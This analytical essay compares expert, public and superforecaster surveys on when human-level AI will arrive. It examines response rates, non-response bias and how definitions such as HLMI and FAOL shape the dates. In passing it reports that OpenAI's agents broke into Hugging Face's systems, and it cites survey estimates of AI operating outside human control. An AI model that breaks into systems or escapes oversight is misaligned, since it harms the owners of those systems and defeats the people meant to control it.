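At least 13% must have chosen 2032 itself, because a median of 2032 means no more than half chose an earlier year. The median 90% year was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a web summary of the results. The practitioners' median 50% and 90% years were eight years apart, compared with 20 years for Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors.

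Respondents also estimated when the move from AGI-like to "ASI-like" systems, which would significantly surpass humans in all domains, would happen. The median year was 2038, although twenty people said it would never happen. The median of respondents' individual gaps between the two events was five years, which need not equal the six years between the median dates of 2032 and 2038.

These respondents are hardly typical security officials, so their answers don't show that security officials in general expect AGI very soon. Among them, 55% had expertise in technology or technology policy, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

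Almost all the respondents agreed that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. If they are right, a random sample of national security staff would have given a later date than 2032. Even a hundred people can share the same bias if they were found through the same networks, though Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, suggest in the foreword that surveying over 100 people kept the group from being too biased in either direction.

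Current events may also have affected the answers. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says that the survey opened just after Anthropic's powerful new model, Claude Mythos, appeared. It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The survey had no earlier round, so nobody knows whether the same people would have said 2032 a year before.

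Their answers about risk varied more than their dates. The median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The web summary wrongly reports 33% as the share of respondents who expected loss of control. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which doesn't fit a median of 33%.

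Twenty-six percent of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and the same share were sceptical.

The survey then asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents (35%) set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to give a figure. Among the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 45% estimated the risk in a higher range than their own limit, and another 16% estimated it in the same range. The report's headline finding, that 61% put the risk at or above what they consider acceptable, is therefore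 based on about half of the sample. The other half includes everyone who found either question too hard to answer, and they may well be less alarmed or just less certain.

### The public and the superforecasters

The national security survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether practitioners expect AGI earlier than AI researchers do. Surveys of both insiders and outsiders are more useful for that comparison.

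Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compared AI researchers and roboticists with people outside both fields. AI Impacts reports 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and 548 non-experts. The AI researchers had published at two major AI conferences. The roboticists had published at a robotics conference or were fellows of a professional engineering institute. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the non-experts were online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players.

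The median 50% year for HLMI was 2061 for the AI researchers, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the non-experts. (*Forecasting Transformative AI* swaps the two expert dates, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* assigns 2061 to the AI researchers.) The machine-learning researchers in the 2016 ESPAI gave a median of 2057 to a nearly identical question. The medians for these three neighbouring fields were therefore within eight years of each other, while the non-experts' median was at least 18 years earlier than any of them. Walsh concluded that public expectations might need dampening, but his non-experts weren't a sample of the public, since they had all just chosen to read an article about an AI beating humans at poker.

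Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 members of the US public in 2018 and found an even earlier date. *High-level machine intelligence*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, reports that the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI Impacts' method of combining the answers gives 2026 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers surveyed in 2016. AI Impacts also lists a 2019 GovAI survey of 296 AI researchers, for which the year was 2059.

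Part of this gap could come from the wording. The public was asked about machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 researchers were asked about machines better than human workers at every task. GovAI doubts that wording explains much, because the gap is so large and because an earlier pilot survey gave similar results. The pilot isn't strong evidence, though, because GovAI says it used the researchers' definition, but the question it prints is about programs with the intelligence of an average person. Both surveys asked the public about less capable machines than the researchers were asked about, so we can't tell from them how the public would have answered under a more demanding definition.

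The same survey allows a cleaner comparison. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave medians of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068, while everyone else gave medians of 54% and 88%. Technical education seems to have made people somewhat more cautious, mostly about the long run, but they were still far more optimistic than AI researchers.

By 2026 the public no longer consistently gave the earliest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a LEAP survey held in April and May of that year. For one question, respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

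LEAP also had a question about AGI, with a much higher bar than the national security survey's. It required a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's summary doesn't give a date for the public.

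These dates are 15 to 18 years later than 2032, even though the surveys they come from overlapped with the national security one by almost two weeks. The wording could explain the whole gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing among others a public forecasting question about "weakly general" AI. But the superforecasters' date was 2047, so how close the two groups are depends heavily on which definition the forecasters were given.

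### Whether outsiders expect it later

The table below sets the groups outside AI research beside the experts in each comparison.

| Comparison | Group | Its 50% year | Experts' 50% year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, HLMI | Readers of an article on poker AI | 2039 | 2061 | 22 years earlier |
| Walsh, HLMI | Roboticists | 2065 | 2061 | 4 years later |
| GovAI, HLMI | US public | 2026 | 2061 (2016 ESPAI, stricter definition) | 35 years earlier |
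| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Superforecasters | 2047 | 2050 | 3 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour software tasks | Superforecasters | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour software tasks | US public | 2037 | 2030 | 7 years later |

The outsiders gave a later date in only two of the six comparisons, and by at most seven years. LEAP's experts also include economists and others who don't build AI, so its comparisons are not strictly between AI researchers and everyone else.

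The public's forecast was decades earlier than the experts' in 2018 and seven years later than theirs in 2026. The public may have changed its mind, or the difference may come from the questions. Most people have some idea of what it means for a machine to do human jobs, the subject in 2018, but very few follow the software benchmarks used in 2026, and someone unfamiliar with them might well choose a safely distant year. Nobody has asked the same sample of the public both questions.

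Roboticists are technical people who don't mainly work on AI, so they probably resemble Bainbridge's contributors more than newspaper readers do. Their forecast was only four years later than the AI researchers' forecast. A shortage of AI specialists among Bainbridge's contributors is therefore a weak explanation for a date as late as 2085, unless nanotechnologists and cognitive scientists are much more doubtful about AI than roboticists are.

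### Whose view should count

The usual reason for asking AI researchers is that they know the technology, but this knowledge hasn't led them to agree on a date. The 2016 respondents had all passed peer review at the same conferences, yet the forecasts of those from China and the United States were 48 years apart. Researchers with more experience or more citations didn't give noticeably different dates from the others. Perhaps all of them know enough about the present, and their remaining disagreement is about things that nobody knows.

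Citations are arguably the wrong measure of expertise, and surveys should instead ask people who work with the newest models before anyone else sees them. That is a decent reason to include company researchers, whose experience is real and recent. But they also have the most money and reputation tied to fast progress, so it is hard to tell how much their answers reflect hope rather than what they have seen.

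The standard objection to asking specialists is self-selection. If people go into AI because they expect great things from it, their dates should be too early. The results support this within the field, where AGI enthusiasts gave dates eight to ten years earlier than other researchers did. But the AI researchers in Walsh's survey and the 2016 ESPAI gave much later dates than the outsiders did, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. Perhaps working on AI every day shows people how often it fails, and this outweighs their initial optimism. Academic culture may also reward doubt, as some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought.

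Outsiders are free of that bias, but it is less clear what their dates are based on. They may shift with the news. This fits the readers of the poker article well, and might fit the national security practitioners, who were surveyed after a major model launch. It does not fit LEAP's public. The LEAP panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, after nine months full of AI news. The public's average rose by just 0.07 of a level, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters, who have a record of good forecasting, moved most, and good forecasters are supposed to update on news.

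That record is the best argument for asking superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research from 2015 that found they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Subject experts have a poorer reputation for forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper argues that AI researchers may do better, because progress in many technologies has been quite regular over the long term and researchers are well placed to extend the trends.

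People who know a subject may also be unable to express a forecast. In the national security survey, 17 of the 111 respondents gave years that were out of order, such as a 90% year earlier than their 50% year, and two more gave theirs in exactly reverse order. The team kept the 50% years of the 17 but excluded their other two years from the analysis of uncertainty.

Superforecasters know less about AI than the experts do, but so far their answers haven't been very different. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they were within three years of the experts on both dates, and the two groups' forecasts for the longest software task that AI could handle by the end of the year were 3.5 and 3.4 hours. Both groups may be reading the evidence well, or the superforecasters may be relying on the experts' views. Superforecasters also showed their accuracy on geopolitical questions that tournament organisers could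 score within a few years, and a forecast of AGI in 2047 would take much longer to score.

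## Getting people to answer, and judging who stayed out

A survey with a sensible respondent pool can still have non-response bias. If one camp is keener to answer than another, the published date shifts towards the keener camp's forecasts.

An invented example gives an idea of how far it can lean. A pool consists of two equal groups. Everyone in the first group gives the event a 50% chance within 30 years, and everyone in the second gives it a 50% chance within 74 years. (These were the 2016 medians for researchers who had studied in Asia and in North America.) Each person's curve is exponential, meaning that the chance of the event is the same every year for as long as it hasn't happened. With *t* as the number of years from now, the two curves are:

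*F₁*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

*F₂*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/74)

If both groups reply at the same rate, the averaged curve weights them equally, as ½*F₁* + ½*F₂*. It passes 50% at about 46 years, where the first group puts the chance at 65% and the second at 35%.

Suppose the first group replies half as often as the second. It then supplies one reply in three, and the averaged curve becomes ⅓*F₁* + ⅔*F₂*. This curve passes 50% at about 54 years, when the two groups put the chance at 71% and 40%. That is eight years later than before, although nobody's forecast has changed. If the second group replies half as often as the first instead, the curve passes 50% at about 39 years.

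This can happen even when the response rate is high. If 10% of each group replies, the survey gives 46 years, which is the right answer for this pool. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 60%, but the survey gives 54 years. The result is skewed when people's willingness to reply is related to their views. Survey-makers can't observe that relationship directly, because they don't have the views of the people who didn't reply.

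### How AI Impacts gets its replies

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, all the authors it could find contact details for at six venues: the three top machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The two earlier rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool probably didn't change the results much.

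Choosing respondents from a list of published authors stops survey-makers from picking people whose views they already know, and stops participants from passing the survey on to like-minded friends. Other researchers accept some of that risk to reach people who aren't on any list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, drew on the research team's own database, nominations from participants, professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. Field and colleagues also asked their first interviewees for names, but encouraged them to suggest people who might disagree with them, which makes a chain of recommendations less likely to stay within one circle of friends.

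A self-selected sample can differ greatly from one drawn from a list of authors. At a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, using a question adapted from ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains a good part of this difference, but the paper also lists changes to the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

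The ESPAI invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people's level of worry wouldn't affect whether they took part. It did link to earlier surveys in the series, where readers could have found questions about extinction, though Grace says in her FAQ for AI Impacts that the linked pages don't display those questions prominently.

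AI Impacts also sends an announcement before the invitation, pays respondents (recently $50 each for about 15 minutes) and sends many reminders. The reminders seem to matter a great deal. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The response rate was 8% or 9% whichever logos she used, compared with the roughly 17% AI Impacts gets after several reminders. She was trying to raise the response rate, not run a careful experiment, and she changed other things at the same time. Still, she thinks she would have noticed if a safety organisation's logo had attracted many worried researchers.

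Once people open the survey, the software assigns them questions at random. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts ask about more topics without making the survey longer. Some results therefore have small numbers beside them, which readers have mistaken for a sign that most people skipped those questions. On average, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even the most-skipped question, on when machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. Having fewer people answer each question makes the results less precise, but random assignment doesn't bias them toward any opinion.

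### What counts as a low response rate

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted answered at least one question, and 14% reached the last one. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the response rate was 10%, but AI Impacts had invited almost a quarter of those respondents by mistake and later removed them. Dividing the remaining 1,580 by the 19,874 invitations gives 8%, which understates the response rate for the intended pool because the total still includes the mistaken invitations.

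The table compares these rates with those of other expert surveys, including a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. Grace uses that survey as her main comparison because it recruited people in a similar way. She says it was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, which would be about 4,250 people.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
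| Müller and Bostrom, Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, national security | 350 | 111 | 32% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, invitations the team could track | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | About 10% |
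| O'Donovan and colleagues | Not given by Grace | About 4,250 | 4% |

People who attended conferences on AGI had the highest response rate. They were also the group most likely to be enthusiasts, and they replied because they cared about the subject. Researchers could therefore get a high response rate by inviting only enthusiasts.

Grace argues that 15% isn't low for a survey of this kind. She cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. Specialists such as scientists also tend to reply less than other people. This is a fair defense of AI Impacts' recruiting, but it is little evidence about bias, since a typical large survey may be biased too.

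Grace also criticizes the O'Donovan survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed responses. She wrote this before the 2024 ESPAI results came out, and AI Impacts had to exclude an even larger share of that survey's completed responses. Removing people who should never have been invited is reasonable, but the need to do so shows that the 2024 mailing list contained many errors.

### The dispute over the missing 85%

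Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is a post presenting the 2023 survey results in pictures. A commenter called lilly suspected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, that such researchers may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did. Lilly welcomed the steps AI Impacts had taken to address this problem but still doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate.

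lilly is right that a 15% response rate can't rule out bias. If half of the respondents hold some opinion, they make up 7.5% of the people contacted. Nobody knows what the other 85% think, so the share of everyone contacted who hold that opinion could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about why people didn't respond.

Much of Grace's reply is about when people dropped out. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Given the response rate, this means that of every 100 researchers contacted, roughly 82 never saw a question, 3 looked and left, and 15 answered at least one. The 82 had little to judge the survey by except an email that didn't mention risk. Even the 3 who looked and left could see only three pages before the software required an answer, and human extinction first came up on the third.

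About 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the later question on extinction. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. So unworried people quitting the survey can't have produced the headline risk figure.

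The vague invitation guards against self-selection better on the questions about risk than on those about dates. People invited to a survey on "the future of AI progress" don't know that it will ask about extinction, but they do know that it will ask about the future of AI. A researcher who considers all such forecasting silly can therefore delete the email, and might well have given a very late date. On the other hand, someone who expects AI to change everything soon may be too busy building it to answer surveys.

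Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A handful wrote in to check that colleagues with the same interest had been invited. But she thinks safety researchers are too few to affect the results much. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs.

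She then excludes everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought. Those who remain had at most discussed it a few times, so concern about it probably wasn't why they took part. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the people who didn't respond, because among people who have thought little about advanced AI, those who agree to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about its future may still differ from those who don't reply.

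### Checks on who replied

In 2023, AI Impacts also looked up public information about many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Most groups had replied at similar rates, with two main exceptions.

Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten of the people invited were women, which limits how much their lower response rate can skew the results. They would make up about 6.6% of the replies instead of 10%. If their average probability for some outcome was ten percentage points lower than men's, the survey's overall average would be too high by about a third of a point.

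People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI earlier and rated its risks higher than others did. If more of them had replied, the survey would therefore have reported earlier dates and higher risks, which is the opposite of what most critics suspect.

In the two-group example, if the first group replies at 84% of the average rate, it supplies 42% of the replies instead of 50%, and the forecast moves from 46 years to about 49, an error of about three years. The real error was probably smaller, since under a third of the 2016 respondents had studied in Asia.

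A difference of a few years is similar in size to the change between the last two rounds, when the HLMI date moved five years earlier, though it is small compared with the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If one large group's response rate changed between rounds, part of that kind of shift could come from who answered. The checks Grace describes are for 2023. A smaller share of people replied in 2024, and the interpretation of the latest change depends partly on whether the same groups were less likely to respond that year.

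The dates are also more sensitive than the risk figures to who replies. The 5% risk is a median, and people tend to give round numbers, so adding or removing a few unworried respondents may not change it. The HLMI date comes from averaging everyone's curves, so it shifts whenever one camp's share of the respondents changes. Of Grace's checks, only the regional comparison shows the direction of the error in the date. She doesn't say whether people who had thought little about advanced AI gave the same dates as everyone else.

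AI Impacts could compare respondents with non-respondents only on traits it could look up, such as gender and education, and not on their opinions of AI forecasting.

### Asking the people who refused

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely, or thought the idea was confused, would be less inclined to reply to their 2012–13 survey. They had some reason to worry, because the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered even asking the question a waste of time.

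So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group because they thought its bias was in the opposite direction, and the Greek association because they couldn't tell which of its members had replied. Three people answered. Two were from the most-cited group and expected HLMI earlier than was typical for that group. The third, from the Thessaloniki group, gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean.

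Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but they admitted that the sample was tiny. That is about as much as anyone could conclude, because the follow-up had the same weakness as the original survey. 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and those who don't respond even to personal pleading may have the strongest objections.

Dreyfus would probably have answered "never" or something close to it. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians, so his refusal may not have changed the published median of 2040. Refusals like his would have had more effect on the small count of people who said "never". Grace's check on people who had thought little about advanced AI would also miss someone like Dreyfus, who had thought about AI for decades and stayed out because he had decided the forecasters were wrong.

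AI Impacts made a smaller attempt in 2024, when it gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly say why. Of the twelve who used it, two said that one of their reasons was to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace mentions 10% as a rough figure for the share of non-respondents who stay out because of their opinions, though she thinks that is probably too high. Twelve answers are too few to check this, and someone who ticks "no time" might have found the time if the subject had worried them more.

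Grace suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50. If AI Impacts chose those people at random and the extra money brought in, say, 40% of them instead of 10%, it could compare their answers with everyone else's. Similar dates would suggest that reluctant researchers think much like willing ones, while a difference would show which way the usual sample leans and by roughly how much. The test would be expensive and would still miss anyone who, like Dreyfus, objects on principle, but it would provide evidence about people the present checks can't reach.

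### Researchers who never get an invitation

Payment and reminders can only persuade people who were invited. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. This gap differs from non-response bias because people with no recent paper at those venues were never invited. The response rate doesn't reflect it, and it would remain even if everyone invited had replied.

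If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as Field and colleagues' interviews suggest, the published dates are later than they would be if the survey reached more of them. How much later depends on how many are missing. Adding a few hundred people in a field of tens of thousands would hardly move an average that weights every researcher equally, even if they all expected HLMI within five years. AI Impacts could invite company staff directly, but it would then need another rule for deciding who is eligible, and it would lose the main advantage of a list of published authors, which is that the survey-makers don't choose the names.

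## Wording the event

Two respondents who agree about the future of AI can give dates decades apart because they think the question describes different machines. Bainbridge's question left more to interpretation than most. He asked his contributors when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to make machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". He defined none of these terms and published nothing about how the contributors interpreted them.

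### Readings of brain equivalence

No survey has compared different readings of that sentence, so their effect on the predicted date can only be inferred.

On the least demanding reading, a machine is functionally equivalent to a brain if it can do what a brain does, by any method. Chess programs already meet this standard for chess, though they don't play the way people do. Engineers could use whatever shortcuts they found, so this reading should give the earliest date.

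A cognitive scientist might take the "functions" to be memory, attention, emotion and so on, and expect the machine to have each of them in a recognisably human form. Building it would then first require a decent theory of those functions. The contributors' median date for a computational description of human beliefs, desires and feelings was 2070, so people who read the item this way had a reason to give an even later date for the machine.

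The phrase could also mean a working copy of the brain, with its cells and connections reproduced in software. This definition needn't give the latest date, even though it sounds the hardest to meet, because copying a brain might not require understanding how the mind works. It would require an extremely detailed scan and a huge amount of computing power. Researchers disagree about how promising this approach is, as the AGI enthusiasts and the most-cited authors did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

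Some people would refuse to call a machine equivalent to a brain unless it was conscious, and they might give a very late date or answer "never". This condition would not change the answers of others, such as functionalists, who identify a mental state with the role it plays and so would expect a machine with all of the brain's functions to be conscious.

The other half of the sentence pulls the date earlier, because it covers only the power and knowledge needed to build the machine. Both could exist for years before anyone paid for the machine itself. In the AI Impacts questions about individual tasks, Grace and colleagues limit that delay by counting a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". Bainbridge set no limit. The distinction can matter a lot to people who notice it. The Dartmouth voters of 2006 were much more likely to expect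 the knowledge within fifty years than the machine. But Bainbridge's contributors had a long list to get through, and many may have just imagined a brainlike machine and guessed when it would appear.

The item also sets no conditions on cost, speed or physical skill. A machine could be functionally equivalent to a brain even if it cost billions, took a week to form each thought and couldn't do physical work. The brain is presumably an ordinary one, which can't do every job, so the machine wouldn't have to either.

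On the easiest reading, brain equivalence is a lower bar than HLMI, which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet Bainbridge's contributors in 2005 expected brain equivalence to take 80 years, while AI researchers in 2016 expected HLMI to take 45. Pessimism among people outside AI is a weak explanation, because the forecasts of Walsh's roboticists were close to those of the AI researchers. It seems more likely that many contributors had one of the harder readings in mind.

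### What the main definitions cover

Later surveys defined their events more fully. Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because each term might link their questionnaire to a particular camp. They also avoided "human-level", which they expected some people to resist. Instead, they coined their own term and defined it by what the machine can do.

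One expert wrote back to Müller and Bostrom that he or she couldn't say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most human professions", which could mean most of the different professions or the professions in which most people work. These meanings differ greatly because a few occupations, such as selling and driving, employ many people. A machine that could do the twenty most common jobs might replace a large share of workers and still fail at most professions.

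Respondents also seem not to have paid close attention to the definition. Müller and Bostrom asked them which research approaches might lead to such a machine, and about 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only 4% ticked "never" when asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of such a machine existing. Most of that 18% must therefore have either given a year for a machine they thought no method could help to build, or skipped the question about the year.

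The table sets the main definitions beside the 2005 item.

| Definition | The machine has to match or beat | Physical work | Limit on cost | What has to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain equivalence (2005) | A human brain | Not needed | None | The power and knowledge to build it exist |
| HLMI in the lower sense (2012–13) | A typical human, in most professions | Included, but some physical professions could be among the exceptions | None | The machine exists |
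| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Human workers, at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | It is feasible |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Human workers, in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | People could build the machines |
| GovAI's survey of the US public (2018) | The median human, at almost all economically relevant tasks | Included, with room for exceptions | None | Someone has built it |
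| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | A professional in the top tenth, at nearly all non-physical work in mainly non-physical occupations | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour | A commercial system exists, and most of the panel agrees that it qualifies |
| AGI (Cybernews, 2026) | A well-trained person, at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Excluded | None | The system exists |

None of these definitions requires adoption, meaning that employers replace people with machines. LEAP's comes closest, since the system must be on sale.

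AI Impacts compares machines with "human workers" but doesn't specify whether it means average workers or the best ones, so readers can disagree about the standard. GovAI describes it as machines "being better than all humans at all tasks", which is a possible reading but stricter than the original wording.

The definitions can't be ranked simply from easy to hard, either. LEAP requires a machine to match a professional in the top tenth, but the machine needs no physical skill and can cost several times as much as a person. HLMI is harder in both of those respects. Going by the definitions alone, HLMI should come later, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026. Different people answered, and LEAP's date also has to allow time for a panel to agree. Still, it would be a mistake to predict a survey's date from how demanding its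 definition looks.

### Every task, but not every occupation

AI Impacts has run the cleanest test of wording, because it randomly assigns respondents to questions about either HLMI or FAOL. The two groups should be much alike, so large differences in their dates must come from the questions.

Both groups receive nearly the same instructions. Respondents must judge feasibility, not adoption, and ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. The HLMI group then estimates when machines will be able to do every task.

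The FAOL group answers questions about individual occupations before the question about FAOL itself. AI Impacts first defines when an occupation becomes fully automatable, and respondents estimate when this will happen for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that will happen.

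The dates below for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The last column is the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI.

| Round | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

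Since 2022, researchers' expected waits for machines that could do every task and for machines that could do every occupation have both shrunk. The gap between the waits has almost halved, but their ratio has kept rising. In 2024, the expected wait for every occupation was about four times as long as the wait for every task.

The FAOL date has also changed much more between surveys. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in one year, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. About half of the respondents give probabilities for years that AI Impacts chooses, the last usually fifty years away. Their contribution to a date like 2116 therefore comes from extending a fitted curve well past the years they were asked about.

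Most people who cite these surveys mention only the earlier date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the headline figure as "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has a similar warning beside the result. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers don't expect human-level machines until the next century.

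### Why the dates should nearly coincide

An occupation is either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labor (FAOL) can't come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Impacts definition of FAOL even refers to an occupation as "the task".

If *T*ₕ is the year of HLMI and *T*ₒ the year of FAOL, then *T*ₒ ≤ *T*ₕ, and for every year *t*:

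P(*T*ₒ ≤ *t*) ≥ P(*T*ₕ ≤ *t*)

The probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. If this holds for each person's curves, it also holds for the averages, so the average FAOL curve should reach 50% no later than the average HLMI curve. FAOL could come somewhat earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any job. AI Impacts has found the reverse in all four rounds, with FAOL at least 56 years later than HLMI.

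In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 forecast for FAOL, so researchers' sense of the pace in their own field roughly matches what they expect for tasks. This doesn't prove that the HLMI date is the one researchers really believe, because someone can expect speech recognition to reach human level in 19 years without expecting the same of robotics.

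### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. They point out that only the HLMI question began by telling respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. Perhaps the FAOL group was allowing for wars and other disasters.

The 10% years make this very hard to believe. In 2023 the HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so in 2037, halfway between, it should have been at about 30%. The FAOL curve was at only 10% in 2037. Suppose the two events are really the same, and let *q* be the chance of a major disruption before 2037. Even if such a disruption ended AI research for good, then:

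P(FAOL by 2037) ≥ (1 − *q*) × P(HLMI by 2037, without disruption)

0.10 ≥ (1 − *q*) × 0.30, so *q* ≥ 0.67

For this explanation to hold, researchers would have to think a catastrophe was about twice as likely as not to stop science within 14 years, and few people of any profession think that. The 30% is interpolated between two published points, but changing it by a few percentage points doesn't make the explanation plausible. Respondents would also have to have noticed that a question lacked an instruction, even though they had never seen the version that included it.

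The questions that come before FAOL are a more likely explanation for its later dates. FAOL arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable, and respondents have just tried to think of an occupation that might be last. The HLMI group doesn't first look for the last task. Someone who has just thought hard about an occupation such as priest or prime minister will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

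But the gap already appears when respondents date individual occupations. In the 2016 survey, people who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 30 years, yet they put AI research 109 years away. For people who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. If AI research is a task, it can't take longer than every task. In 2023, respondents again dated both surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI. The search for the last occupation can't explain this, because respondents date the named jobs first. It can only explain why FAOL comes later than those jobs, and in 2016 the Asian group put FAOL at 104 years, slightly before AI research, one of the occupations it includes.

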